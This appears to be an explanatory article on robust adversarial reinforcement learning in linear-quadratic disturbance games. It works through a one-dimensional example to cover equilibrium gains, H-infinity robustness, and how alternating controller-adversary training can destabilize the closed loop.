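# Convergence and stability of robust adversarial training in linear-quadratic games

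## What is a disturbance game, and why study its linear-quadratic case?

Robust adversarial training teaches a controller, the rule that steers a robot or another machine, by letting it practise against an opponent that disturbs the machine. This practice is a disturbance game, in which one player chooses control inputs to keep a cost low and the other chooses disturbances to make it high. For most machines, nobody can compute how two perfect players would behave, so nobody can tell how close a training run came to the best possible controller. The linear-quadratic (LQ) case is an exception because the machine follows linear equations, the cost is quadratic, and solving a matrix equation gives each player's best strategy. Researchers can run a training scheme on an LQ game and compare the result with the best strategy.

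### From the simulator to the adversary

Controllers of this kind usually come from reinforcement learning (RL), in which an algorithm tries a policy (a rule that turns what the machine senses into what it does), records the reward, and adjusts the policy to increase it. Trials on real hardware take time and can break things, so many are run in a simulator. But no simulator matches the real world exactly. The real floor may be more slippery or the real leg heavier, and the machine can then fall over using a policy that walked it well in simulation.

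Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, took their remedy from control theory, which treats an error in the model as an extra force on the machine. For example, if the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the extra friction acts like a push on the foot where it touches the floor. A policy that withstands all such pushes should also withstand the change of floor. There are too many possible pushes to try them all, so Pinto and colleagues trained a second policy, the adversary, to find the damaging ones. They called this procedure robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL).

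1. Give the controller (the "protagonist" in their paper) and the adversary random starting parameters.
2. Freeze the adversary. Run both policies together in the simulator, collect a batch of trajectories, and use the rewards to improve the controller. Do this a set number of times.
3. Freeze the controller. Collect new batches and improve the adversary, whose reward is the controller's reward with the sign reversed.
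4. Go back to step 2, and continue until the policies settle or the planned number of rounds is over.

The reason for the swapping is that a controller trained against one fixed adversary may learn little more than how to counter that adversary's particular behavior. The designer sets the difficulty by capping the force the adversary may apply. With a cap of zero, the procedure is ordinary RL. A very high cap makes learning unstable, and in the extreme no controller can do the task.

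Pinto and colleagues reported better and more robust policies on simulated robots but did not prove that the alternation converges. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020) studied this question for the LQ case in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* and found that the alternation can destabilize even a system with a single state variable.

The idea of a learned opponent predates RARL. *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Morimoto and Doya, 2005) set an "actor" against a "disturber" in a game taken from H-infinity control, the branch of control engineering that limits how strongly a system can amplify disturbances. The game penalized the disturber for each push, through a term in the reward that grew with the square of the disturbance, instead of capping its force.

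In the 2000 conference version, Morimoto and Doya tried this on a pendulum. Near the upright position, linear equations describe the motion well, and the exact solution is known from theory. The learned value function (the estimate of future reward from each state) converged to that solution, and the actor and the disturber came close to theirs. On the nonlinear task of swinging the pendulum up, a policy trained with a weight of 1 kg still succeeded with 3 kg and thirty times the friction, where a standard RL policy failed. Morimoto and Doya began the linear test with a controller that already stabilized the pendulum, whereas RARL starts from random parameters without ensuring that they stabilize the system.

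The approach is still in use. *Learning H-Infinity Locomotion Control* (Long, Yu and colleagues, 2024) trains a four-legged robot's policy against a learned disturber, and *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation* (2025) applies the same type of two-player game to a quadrotor.

### Linear dynamics, feedback and stability

The state x of a machine is the list of numbers that describes it at one moment, such as the angle and angular velocity of a pendulum. In the LQ game the next state is a linear function of the present state, the control input u and the disturbance w:

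xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + Cwₜ

The matrix A says what the system does when left alone, B how the control acts on it, and C how the disturbance does. Both players observe the state and react to it in proportion. The controller plays u = −Kx and the adversary w = −Lx, where the matrices K and L are their gains. Inserting these rules gives the closed loop, the system with both players at work:

xₜ₊₁ = (A − BK − CL)xₜ

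The spectral radius of the matrix in brackets is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. If it is below 1, the state decays to zero from any starting point and the pair (K, L) is stabilizing. If it is above 1, the state grows without limit from almost every starting point.

Zhang, Hu and Başar used a one-dimensional system small enough to check by hand, with A = 2.7, B = −0.45 and C = −0.15. With no control and no disturbance, the state grows by a factor of 2.7 at every step. A gain of K = −4.6 with no disturbance reduces the factor to 2.7 − 0.45 × 4.6 = 0.63, so the state shrinks by more than a third at every step. Without a disturbance, any K between about −8.22 and −3.78 keeps the factor between −1 and 1. An adversary with gain L adds 0.15L to the factor, so a positive L pushes it towards 1.

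Stability matters for learning as well as for the machine. If the state grows without limit, a policy's total cost is generally not finite, and Zhang, Hu and Başar point out that learning then cannot proceed because there is no finite cost to improve.

### The cost, and why the adversary pays

At each step the players incur the stage cost

xᵀQx + uᵀ(Ru)u − wᵀ(Rw)w

where Q, Ru and Rw are positive definite matrices (in one dimension, positive numbers) that the designer picks. The first term penalizes distance from the target state, which is zero. The second is the price of control effort, without which the controller could react with unlimited force. The third is the adversary's effort penalty, which enters with a minus sign because the adversary wants the total to be high. The cost of a pair of gains, J(K, L), is the sum of the stage costs over all future steps, averaged over random starting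 states. The game is zero-sum: what one player gains, the other loses.

The third term penalizes the adversary's effort, which keeps the adversary from raising the cost without bound. In the one-dimensional system, Zhang, Hu and Başar set Q = 1, Ru = 1 and Rw = 2.0736. Suppose the controller plays K = −5.4957, which gives a factor of about 0.227 without disturbance. If there were no penalty, the adversary would raise L towards 5.15, the factor would approach 1, and the cost would grow without bound. With the penalty, this strategy fails because once L exceeds 3.88, the penalty is larger than the other two terms combined at every step and the total cost becomes negative. A larger Rw weakens the adversary. If Rw is too small, the game has no solution, as Morimoto and Doya noted for their version.

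Capping the adversary's force, as RARL does, would also restrain it but would make the game harder to analyze. With a quadratic penalty, doubling the state doubles the best response, so strategies proportional to the state are sufficient. This scaling fails under a cap because an adversary already at its limit cannot double its force when the state doubles.

The solution of the game is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by deviating alone. In a zero-sum game it is also a saddle point, meaning that the adversary cannot raise the cost while the controller plays K\*, and the controller cannot lower it while the adversary plays L\*. For the one-dimensional system, Zhang, Hu and Başar give K\* = −5.4957 and L\* = 0.8834. Trying a few alternative strategies from x = 1 confirms that neither player gains by deviating.

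| Controller gain K | Adversary gain L | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| −5.4957 (equilibrium) | 0.8834 (equilibrium) | 33.97 |
| −5.4957 | 0 | 32.90 |
| −5.4957 | 1.7668 | 32.63 |
| −5 | 0.8834 | 36.90 |
| −6 | 0.8834 | 36.01 |

The adversary does worse whether it stops pushing or pushes twice as hard, and the controller does worse on either side of K\*.

### The one-player case and policy gradient

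Without the disturbance, the game becomes the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) problem from control theory, which is to choose the gain K that minimizes the sum of xᵀQx + uᵀ(Ru)u. Engineers who know A and B have long computed this gain by solving a Riccati equation, a quadratic equation for a matrix. In the one-dimensional system, the best gain is K = −5.20, with a cost of 32.2. The game's equilibrium gain, −5.50, makes the controller react somewhat more strongly, and its cost without a disturbance is about 2 percent higher.

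RL takes another route to the same gain. A policy gradient method asks how the cost would change if each entry of K changed slightly, moves K a small step in the direction that lowers the cost, and repeats. Fazel, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, wrote the gradient as

∇J(K) = 2[(Ru + BᵀPB)K − BᵀPA]Σ

Here P is the matrix for which xᵀPx is the total cost from state x under the gain K, and Σ is the state correlation matrix, the sum of xxᵀ over the trajectory, averaged over starting states. At K = −4.6, again from x = 1, the gradient is 19.3. A gradient descent step with step size 0.01 moves K to about −4.79 and cuts the cost from 36.7 to 34.0.

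It was not obvious that such steps lead to the best gain, because the cost can be nonconvex in systems with three or more state variables. Fazel and colleagues exhibit two gains of finite cost whose midpoint has infinite cost. Descent on a nonconvex function can stop at a point that is only better than its neighbours, but they proved that this does not happen in LQR if the starting states vary in every direction. The cost is then "gradient dominated", which means that its excess over the optimum is at most a constant times the squared size of the gradient. The excess is therefore zero wherever the gradient is zero.

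The second ingredient is coerciveness, which means that the cost rises without limit as the gain approaches the edge of the stabilizing set. In the example, this happens as K approaches −3.78 or −8.22. A descent method with small enough steps cannot cross the edge, because it would have to increase the cost to do so. *Towards a Theoretical Foundation of Policy Optimization for Learning Control Policies* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) identifies coerciveness and gradient dominance as the properties that the LQR analysis relies on.

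Fazel and colleagues derived a convergence rate from them. With exact gradients, the number of steps grows only logarithmically with the required accuracy, so each further correct digit takes about the same number of steps. The rate improves with the natural policy gradient, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse of Σ. They also showed that a learner without a model can estimate the gradient by trying random variations of K, and that the number of trials needed grows polynomially with the problem's parameters. All of these results require a stabilizing gain at the start. *Revisiting LQR Control from the Perspective of Receding-Horizon Policy Gradient* (2023) still lists removing that requirement as an active research topic.

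These results helped make LQ problems a testbed for policy learning. *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* (2020) described LQR as a candidate for the standard benchmark in continuous control. Fazel and colleagues had left robustness without a model as an open problem, and the disturbance game is one way to pose it. In that game, RARL takes descent steps in K with L fixed, then ascent steps in L with K fixed. (Zhang, Hu and Başar let the adversary move first.) The LQR proof does not cover this procedure because the adversary tries to raise the cost, so a high cost at the edge of stability does not keep it from crossing that edge.

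### What an exactly solvable case can establish

A counterexample is the strongest result a solvable case can provide. RARL is meant for continuous states and actions, and the LQ game has both. If the alternation fails there with exact gradients, neither a badly chosen neural network nor noisy data can be the cause. In *The Linearization Principle*, Recht (2018) turned this into a rule of thumb that an algorithm that misbehaves on linear models will also misbehave on complicated nonlinear ones. Nobody has proved this rule. A counterexample also doesn't show how often the failure occurs in practice, where starting points and step counts may differ from those that trigger it.

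The LQ case can also yield a sufficient condition on the starting gain and step size that guarantees every later gain is safe and the sequence converges to the equilibrium, along with a convergence rate. Such theorems hold for all LQ games that meet their assumptions, and they are also of some use for other systems. Recht (2018), in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, argues that many systems are close to linear over the range in which they operate, often because engineers made them so. Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), in *Policy Optimization Provably Converges to Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games*, expect insight into the local behaviour of general control problems, since a smooth system is approximately linear close to its operating point.

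A method's success on an LQ game is much weaker evidence than its failure. Recht treats passing the linear test as necessary, but does not claim that it is sufficient. Convergence proofs for a gain matrix do not transfer to a neural network, even when the update rule is the same. A linear model of a pendulum near its upright position does not hold when the pendulum hangs down. The guarantees are fragile even for linear systems. If the controller sees only noisy, partial measurements of the state, the problem becomes linear quadratic Gaussian control, and *Policy Optimization in the Linear Quadratic Gaussian Problem* (2025) describes its cost landscape as highly nonconvex and much harder to analyse. RARL as Pinto and colleagues ran it also differs from the LQ game in that their adversary had a force limit but no penalty for the force it used.

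## When does the game have a solution, and what robustness does it guarantee?

The equilibrium of the one-dimensional system comes from a quadratic equation in one unknown, and larger systems need a matrix version of it. A solution of this equation solves the game only if the effort penalty Rw is large enough. The equilibrium controller then limits the damage from any disturbance, whether or not an adversary chose it.

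### The Riccati equation

Let xᵀP\*x be the total cost from state x when both players do their best. This cost must equal the stage cost now plus the cost from the next state, x₊ = Ax + Bu + Cw. The controller therefore picks u to minimize, and the adversary picks w to maximize,

xᵀQx + uᵀ(Ru)u − wᵀ(Rw)w + x₊ᵀP\*x₊

Setting both derivatives to zero gives (Ru)u = −BᵀP\*x₊ and (Rw)w = CᵀP\*x₊. Inserting these moves into the dynamics gives Λx₊ = Ax, with

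Λ = I + (B Ru⁻¹Bᵀ − C Rw⁻¹Cᵀ)P\*

The generalized algebraic Riccati equation and the two gains follow:

P\* = Q + AᵀP\*Λ⁻¹A

K\* = Ru⁻¹BᵀP\*Λ⁻¹A

L\* = −Rw⁻¹CᵀP\*Λ⁻¹A

*Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses this compact form for games with a fixed number of steps, where P\* changes from step to step. In the endless game, P\* is constant. If the equation has several nonnegative solutions, P\* is the smallest.

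In one dimension, multiplying out gives

sP² − (A² − 1 + sQ)P − Q = 0, where s = B²/Ru − C²/Rw

In the example, s = 0.2025 − 0.0109 = 0.1916 and the positive root is P\* = 33.97, which is the equilibrium cost starting from x = 1. Then Λ = 7.511, and the formulas give K\* = −5.4957 and L\* = 0.8834. When both players use these gains, the state is multiplied by 2.7/7.511 = 0.359 at every step.

Without the C term, this is the Riccati equation of the one-player LQR problem. The adversary's only effect on the equation is to reduce B²/Ru, as a slightly weaker actuator would.

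### What fails when the adversary is too cheap

A zero derivative can mark a minimum as well as a maximum. The adversary's move is a maximum only if the expression above curves downward in w, which requires

Rw − CᵀP\*C positive definite

This is the existence condition. In the example, C²P\* is 0.76 and Rw is 2.07, so it holds with room to spare.

With Rw reduced to 0.5, the Riccati equation still has a positive root, P = 41.09, and the formulas give the gains K = −6.68 and L = 4.45. Under these gains, the state shrinks to 0.36 of its size at every step. But the pair is not an equilibrium, because C²P is now 0.92, which exceeds Rw.

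Suppose the state is zero and the adversary pushes once with strength w, which moves the state by 0.15w. Even with no further disturbance, the lowest possible cost of returning to zero is 32.2 times the square of the state, or about 0.72w². The adversary's penalty for the push is only 0.5w², so the net cost is at least about 0.22w², which the adversary can make as large as it likes by pushing harder. No controller, linear or not, can prevent this, so the upper value of the game, meaning the lowest cost that the controller can guarantee against every adversary, is infinite.

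For this system, the existence condition holds when Rw is above 0.8325. When Rw is between 0.72 and 0.8325, the adversary no longer gains from a single disturbance, but it does gain from a well-chosen sequence of them.

The condition is close to necessary in general. For games with a fixed number of steps, Zhang and colleagues note that the upper value is unbounded if Rw − CᵀP\*C has a negative eigenvalue at any step, which leaves only the case of a zero eigenvalue unresolved. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) states a matching condition as necessary and sufficient for a game with infinitely many steps and random noise added to the adversary's pushes.

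In the 2019 paper on Nash equilibria, Zhang and colleagues add a second condition, that Q − L\*ᵀ(Rw)L\* be positive definite, before they conclude that the pair is a saddle point against every sequence of controls. The one-dimensional system fails this test, since 1 − 2.0736 × 0.8834² is about −0.62. If the adversary keeps using L\*, the controller can drive the total to minus infinity by applying no control. The state then grows by a factor of 2.83 at every step, and the adversary's control penalty, which is subtracted from the total, exceeds the state penalty. The equilibrium inequalities therefore hold for this system only among pairs that keep it stable, which are the only pairs an engineer would consider. The first condition alone guarantees that the game has a value and that (K\*, L\*) is stabilizing.

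### The H-infinity norm

To say what K\* guarantees against disturbances in general, one needs a measure of how strongly a controller lets them through. Fix a stabilizing gain K and define an output z whose squared length is the controller's own part of the stage cost:

xₜ₊₁ = (A − BK)xₜ + Cwₜ

zₜ = (Q + KᵀRuK)^½ xₜ

The closed-loop map T(K) turns a sequence of disturbances into a sequence of outputs, starting from x = 0. Its H-infinity norm is the largest ratio of output size to disturbance size, where the size of a sequence is the square root of its energy, the sum of squares over all steps. For a linear system the worst disturbances are close to pure oscillations, so the norm equals the peak of the frequency response.

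The attenuation level γ is the bound the designer requires on this norm. In the game it corresponds to Rw = γ²I, so the example has γ = 1.44. In their 2020 study of RARL, Zhang and colleagues build Rw into T(K) by dividing the disturbance channel by the square root of Rw, which makes their bound 1. The values below are for the unscaled map, so the bound that applies to them is 1.44.

In one dimension the norm has a closed form. Write a for A − BK. An oscillation of frequency θ reaches the output multiplied by |C|√(Q + RuK²) and divided by the distance between a and the point e^(iθ) on the unit circle. The shortest such distance is 1 − |a|, hence

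norm of T(K) = |C|√(Q + RuK²) / (1 − |A − BK|)

The worst disturbance is a steady push in one direction if a is positive, and a push that changes sign at every step if a is negative. The gain K = −4.6, which looked safe in the undisturbed system, has a norm of 1.91. Among stabilizing gains, only those between about −6.66 and −4.95 have a norm below 1.44.

Gains in this narrower interval are robustly stabilizing. The general definition goes through a Riccati equation for a fixed K:

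P = Q + KᵀRuK + (A − BK)ᵀP̃(A − BK)

P̃ = P + PC(Rw − CᵀPC)⁻¹CᵀP

A stabilizing gain K is robustly stabilizing if this equation has a nonnegative solution with Rw − CᵀPC positive definite. The smallest such solution gives the cost xᵀPx that K incurs against the adversary's best reply. The Bounded Real Lemma, a standard result of robust control, connects the definition to the norm. For a stabilizing K, the following statements are equivalent:

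1. K is robustly stabilizing.
2. Some positive definite P satisfies x₊ᵀPx₊ − xᵀPx + zᵀz − wᵀ(Rw)w < 0 for every x and w that are not both zero, where x₊ = (A − BK)x + Cw.
3. The norm of T(K), scaled by Rw, is below 1.

Summing the inequality over all time steps, starting from x = 0, gives the norm bound. The terms in P cancel in pairs, leaving the energy of z smaller than the Rw-weighted energy of w. The converse is harder to prove in general, but in one dimension it takes only basic algebra, because the Riccati equation for a fixed K is a quadratic in P. It has a real root satisfying Rw − C²P > 0 only if |C|√(Q + RuK²) is at most γ(1 − |a|), which is the norm bound apart from the borderline case. At K = −4.6 the discriminant is negative, so there is no real solution.

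For a fixed gain K, the inequality is linear in P, so a standard semidefinite programming solver can test whether K is robustly stabilizing.

### What the bound guarantees

When the system starts from rest, the controller's cost under K\* is at most 1.17 times the energy of the disturbance, where 1.17 is the square of K\*'s norm, 1.08. This bound holds whether the disturbance comes from a gust of wind, a sensor fault or a trained adversary.

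The second consequence concerns errors in the model, which act as extra forces on the machine. The machine's own motion generates these forces, so they form a loop from z back to w. *Policy Optimization for H₂ Linear Control with H∞ Robustness Guarantee* (Zhang, Hu and Başar, 2019) uses the small-gain theorem (Zames, 1966) to show that if the norm of T(K) is below γ, any stable linear system with a gain below 1/γ can close this loop without destabilizing the machine. This is because a signal going once around the loop comes back smaller than it left.

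In the one-dimensional system, the undisturbed factor under K\* is 0.227, so the theorem's guarantee holds as long as the true A is within 0.77 of the assumed value of 2.7. A true growth factor of 3.4 would still be safe. The tolerance is 0.64 for the LQR gain and 1.00 for K = −6. Knowing only that K\* meets the design level of 1.44 would guarantee a tolerance of 0.58, so the certificate is conservative here.

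Real model errors are rarely linear. In their 2020 study, Zhang and colleagues state that the equilibrium controller also tolerates nonlinear disturbances, citing a textbook for the theory, and suggest reading Cw as the error from linearizing a nonlinear system. For errors that depend only on the current state, the inequality in the Bounded Real Lemma gives an argument, because it holds for every w. Suppose the error is w = f(x), where f may curve, saturate or change over time, as long as wᵀ(Rw)w never exceeds zᵀz. The inequality then implies that xᵀPx falls at every step and the state decays to zero.

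This guarantee holds only if the error acts through the matrix C and respects the bound at every state the machine visits. The error from linearizing a pendulum grows roughly with the cube of the angle, so it can satisfy the bound near upright and violate it further away. The machine is then safe only if it starts close enough to upright.

### Two other problems with the same answer

K\* also solves a problem that has no adversary. In risk-sensitive control, random Gaussian noise disturbs the machine and the controller minimizes

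(2/β) log E exp[(β/2) × total cost]

per time step, where E is the expected value and β sets the aversion to risk. For small β this is approximately the average cost plus β/4 times its variance. The exponential makes rare, expensive runs count for much more than they do in a plain average.

Zhang and colleagues restate a classical result for problems with a fixed number of steps. If β = 1/γ² and the noise has covariance CCᵀ, the risk-sensitive controller and the minimizing player of the game have the same optimal gains. With infinitely many steps, the cost is finite exactly for the stabilizing gains whose norm is below 1/√β, which Zhang and colleagues credit to Glover and Doyle (1988). So the optimal gain is also −5.4957 for a controller that faces only random noise of variance 0.0225, with β = 0.48.

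The two problems are linked because both set one quadratic against another. In the game, a large push hurts the controller but requires effort from the adversary. Under Gaussian noise, a large push does the same damage but is improbable, and its log-probability falls with the square of its size. If β is too high, the damage grows faster than the probability shrinks, and the expectation is infinite. This happens under the same condition that makes the upper value of the game infinite.

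The other problem is mixed H₂/H-infinity design. H₂ control minimizes the average cost under random noise, as LQR does, and the mixed problem also requires the norm of T(K) to be below γ. Both papers describe the game's solution as solving a version of this problem that minimizes an upper bound on the average cost, computed from the Riccati solution for K, instead of the average cost itself. K\* makes that Riccati solution as small as possible, which minimizes all the bounds in common use because they increase with it.

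In the example, the game returns a gain of −5.50 because it minimizes the bound instead of the average cost. Minimizing the average cost subject to a norm below 1.44 would give the LQR gain of −5.20, since its norm is 1.24 and no other gain has a lower average cost.

### The price of robustness

The gains can be compared on three measures. The costs are calculated starting from x = 1, and the average cost under random noise is proportional to the cost without disturbance.

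| Controller gain K | Cost without disturbance | Cost against the best adversary | Norm of T(K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4.6 (stabilizing only) | 36.74 | infinite | 1.91 |
| −5.20 (LQR) | 32.22 | 35.50 | 1.24 |
| −5.4957 (equilibrium) | 32.90 | 33.97 | 1.08 |
| −6 (lowest norm) | 37.00 | 37.00 | 0.912 |

The most robust gain is K = −6, which makes A − BK zero, so the controller cancels the current state in one step. Under nominal conditions, its quadratic cost is 15 percent higher than that of LQR. The norm has a kink at this gain because the worst disturbance switches from constant to alternating, which matters for methods that minimize the norm directly.

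The equilibrium at a chosen γ therefore differs from both the LQR optimum and the most robust controller. As γ falls from infinity to 0.912, the equilibrium gain moves from −5.20 to −6. A less robust controller does not always perform better. The first gain in the table, −4.6, gives worse performance and less robustness than the equilibrium.

In *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compare the game's controller with the LQR controller under random noise alone to see how the extra cost depends on γ. For any gain, the extra cost is quadratic in the gain's difference from the LQR gain, weighted by how widely the state varies under that gain. The difference between the game's gain and the LQR gain shrinks like 1/γ² as the adversary weakens, so the extra cost should shrink like 1/γ⁴. They prove upper and lower bounds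 that both decay at this rate. In the one-dimensional system, starting from x = 1, the extra cost is 0.68 at γ = 1.44 and 0.042 at γ = 2.88, so doubling γ divides it by about 16.

The bounds also show which systems lose more performance when robustness is added. The upper bound grows when the control input can hardly move the state in some direction. Lee and colleagues measure this with the smallest singular value of the controllability gramian, which is the sum of the matrices AᵗBBᵀ(Aᵗ)ᵀ over a number of steps. That singular value corresponds to the direction that is hardest to steer. The lower bound grows when disturbances strongly affect the system that the LQR controller has stabilized. Both results require γ to be sufficiently large, and the upper bound contains an unspecified constant and high powers of several system quantities. The bounds are useful for judging which of two designs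 will lose more performance from added robustness, but not for predicting how much a particular design will lose.

The controller may also see only noisy, partial measurements. In the 2023 simulations, Lee and colleagues found that having both a state that is hard to observe and a state that is hard to steer makes the trade-off worse. With such measurements, computing the controller requires solving several coupled equations. They know of no numerical method that provably converges to the solution, although an alternating procedure worked well in their tests.

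A designer may know roughly how strong the disturbances are but not which value of γ to use. Lee and colleagues therefore cap the adversary's average power and search for the γ at which the adversary uses exactly that much. They raise γ if it uses more and lower γ if it uses less, solving the game again each time. This cap is closer to the force limit in RARL than a fixed penalty is, although it restricts only the average over time and not the size of any single push. Unlike the LQR gain, the resulting gain depends on the amount of random noise.

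In their 2022 paper, Lee and colleagues tested the effect of controllability on a two-state system. The control directly reaches only the second state, and a parameter sets how strongly that state drives the first. When they weakened this link, the gap between the LQR controller and the robust one widened, as the upper bound suggests.

They also compared four controllers on a linear model of a Boeing 747's longitudinal flight: H₂, H-infinity, a mixed design and their own, which they had built for an adversary with an average power of 0.5. The H₂ controller did best under pure random noise, with theirs close behind. Theirs did best against the worst-case disturbance, as expected, since they had designed it for that disturbance. The more informative test used noise whose average drifted slowly up and down, which none of the four controllers was designed for. Their controller had the lowest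 cost in that test too. This is only one aircraft model and one kind of drift, but the result suggests that moderate robustness against an imagined adversary can also help against disturbances that nobody chose.

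## Why can alternating training destabilize the system?

In the LQ game, RARL's alternating training can push the closed loop out of the stable region, even with exact gradients and tiny steps. Pinto and colleagues had tested RARL on five simulated machines, from an inverted pendulum to a two-legged walker, and claimed that it improves the stability of training. Zhang and colleagues found that either the adversary or the controller can destabilize the loop on the one-dimensional system. Both failures occur because the cost of the game, unlike the cost in LQR, does not reliably keep a player's updates within the stable region.

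### What keeps descent safe in LQR

With no adversary, the stage cost is at least q|x|², where q is the smallest eigenvalue of Q. The total cost is therefore at least q times the sum of |x|² over all steps. As a gain approaches the edge of the stabilizing set, the state dies out more and more slowly, this sum grows without limit, and the cost grows with it. In the one-dimensional system, starting from x = 1, the cost is

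J(K) = (1 + K²) / (1 − m²), where m = 2.7 + 0.45K

The numerator is never below 1, and the denominator goes to zero at both edges.

The LQR cost is coercive, which keeps small descent steps inside the stable region. This argument requires Q to be positive definite, because otherwise the state could grow in a direction that doesn't add to the cost.

### The cost of the game at the edge of stability

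With both players at work, the cost from x = 1 is

J(K, L) = (Q + RuK² − RwL²) / (1 − m²), where m = 2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L

The numerator is the stage cost at x = 1, and it can now have either sign. As m approaches 1, the denominator still goes to zero, but the effect on the cost depends on the numerator. The table shows three controllers as the adversary raises L towards the value where m = 1.

| Controller gain K | L at the edge (m = 1) | Numerator at the edge | Cost as L approaches the edge |
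|---|---|---|---|
| −4.6 | 2.47 | 9.5 | plus infinity |
| −4.946 | 3.50 | 0 | 48.4 |
| −5.4957 (equilibrium) | 5.15 | −23.9 | minus infinity |

The adversary seeks a higher cost, so only the last row works like LQR. There the cost falls before the edge of the stable region, which keeps the adversary away from it. In the first row the cost rises towards the edge, so the adversary moves towards it. The middle row is the borderline case. As L goes from 0 to 3.50, the cost rises smoothly from 32.9 to 48.4, so someone who watched only the cost during training would not notice when the loop became unstable.

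The cost can be finite even well outside the stable region. With K = −4.6 and L = 3.27, the state grows by 12 percent at every step, but the two players' terms cancel, so each stage cost and the total are zero.

Bu, Ratliff and Mesbahi (2019), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Sequential Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games*, describe the same problem for systems of any size. The cost depends on the state only through the combined weight Q + KᵀRuK − LᵀRwL. If a closed-loop mode does not decay but is unobservable through this weight, meaning that it adds nothing to the cost, then the sum converges even though the system is unstable. They conclude that the cost is no longer a valid indicator of stability.

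Each player faces an LQR problem when the other's gain is fixed. With L fixed, the controller's problem has dynamics A − CL and state weight Q − LᵀRwL, which may have negative eigenvalues. With K fixed, and the sign of the cost reversed so that the adversary minimizes, the adversary's state weight is −(Q + KᵀRuK). This is negative definite, so the adversary always benefits from large states. Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019) add that the cost is nonconvex for one player and nonconcave for the other, and that this made it hard to show that the iterates of a policy gradient method remain stabilizing.

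As the equilibrium of the one-dimensional system showed, the controller can also benefit from a growing state when Q − LᵀRwL is not positive semidefinite. Bu and colleagues therefore suggest requiring both players to keep the system stable. They add an infinite penalty to the cost for any K that no L could stabilize, and for any L that no K could stabilize. This penalty excludes nothing in the one-dimensional system, where every K is stabilizing together with some L. A stricter penalty on unstable pairs (K, L) would mark the boundary of the stable region correctly, but it would not steer a gradient method away from that boundary, because it is zero throughout the stable region and leaves the gradient there unchanged.

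### First failure: the adversary has no best reply

In their first example, Zhang and colleagues started adversarial training from a gain that stabilizes the undisturbed system, as an engineer reasonably might. They set K = −4.6 and L = 0, where the factor is 0.63, well within the stable range, and let the adversary improve L while K stayed fixed.

The adversary used the natural policy gradient. In this system, one step with step size η adds 2η(0.15Jm − 2.0736L) to L, where J is the cost from x = 1. The first term is what the adversary gains by making the state larger, and the second is the penalty for the push.

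| Adversary gain L | Factor m | Cost J | Change in L per unit of step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 36.7 | 6.9 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 51.3 | 7.9 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 102.6 | 20 |
| 2.4 | 0.99 | 513 | 143 |
| 2.46 | 0.999 | 4,808 | 1,431 |

The penalty always stays smaller than the gain. The steps get longer as L approaches the stability boundary at 2.467, and then L crosses it. A smaller step size only delays the crossing, which takes about fifty steps at a step size of 0.005 and roughly 2.4 billion at the 10⁻¹⁰ that Zhang and colleagues used.

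Beyond the edge of the stable region, the true cost is infinite, but the equation a program would solve to compute it still has a solution. At L = 2.5 that solution is −918, which does not correspond to any trajectory. An implementation that does not check the spectral radius could keep computing gradients from this value.

For K = −4.6, the adversary has no best L because the cost rises without limit as L approaches the stability boundary, so a better optimizer would not fix the problem. Zhang and colleagues report that Matlab could not solve the corresponding Riccati equation either.

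### When does the adversary have a best reply?

In one dimension, the answer follows from the numerator. Write a for A − BK, the factor without the adversary, and suppose a is positive. Raising the factor to 1 takes an L of size (1 − a)/|C|. Inserting this into the numerator shows that it is positive there if

Q + RuK² > Rw(1 − a)²/C²

Taking square roots and rearranging gives

|C|√(Q + RuK²) / (1 − a) > √Rw

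The left side is the H-infinity norm of T(K), and the right side is the attenuation level γ. If a is negative, the same calculation at the other edge, where the factor is −1, gives the same inequality with |a| in place of a.

So there are three cases:

1. If the norm is above γ, the cost tends to plus infinity at the nearer edge and the adversary has no best reply.
2. If the norm equals γ, the cost approaches a finite limit at the edge. The adversary can get as close to this limit as it likes but cannot reach it with a stabilizing L.
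3. If the norm is below γ, the numerator is negative at both edges. The cost tends to minus infinity there, and being continuous in between, it has a maximum.

In the third case, the maximum is the cost's only peak. The values of L that yield a cost of at least P satisfy a quadratic inequality in which L² has the coefficient C²P − Rw. Robust stability keeps this coefficient negative for every P up to the maximum, so these values form a single interval for each such P, and the cost cannot have two peaks. For K = −4.6, the norm is 1.91, above the limit of 1.44.

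The match arises because an adversary whose L makes the factor exactly 1 keeps the state constant, and therefore its own push too. A constant push is also the worst disturbance under the H-infinity norm when a is positive. The sign of the numerator shows whether the damage from that push exceeds the penalty on it.

For systems of any size, Zhang and colleagues state that a robustly stabilizing K guarantees a finite optimum for the adversary and a unique stabilizing gain that attains it,

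L(K) = (−Rw + CᵀPC)⁻¹CᵀP(A − BK)

with P from the Riccati equation for a fixed K. The Bounded Real Lemma helps to explain why. Its inequality is strict, so for some small ε > 0 and some positive definite P,

x₊ᵀPx₊ − xᵀPx + zᵀz − wᵀ(Rw)w ≤ −ε|x|²

If the adversary plays any stabilizing L, summing over a trajectory leaves

total cost ≤ x₀ᵀPx₀ − ε × (sum of |x|²)

At the edge of stability, the average of that last sum over the starting states grows without limit, so the cost goes to minus infinity. A robustly stabilizing K therefore gives the adversary's problem the same protection against instability that LQR has automatically. A merely stabilizing K does not, as the first example shows. Zhang and colleagues write that the coercivity used for LQR does not hold in the adversary's problem. They instead adapt an argument by contradiction from Bu and colleagues to prove that the ascent stays stable.

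An imbalance similar to the one in the first example can also occur in training with neural networks. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* describes hard-to-stabilize systems for which a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable policy. According to the paper, such an adversary can destabilize the system and bias the data collected during training.

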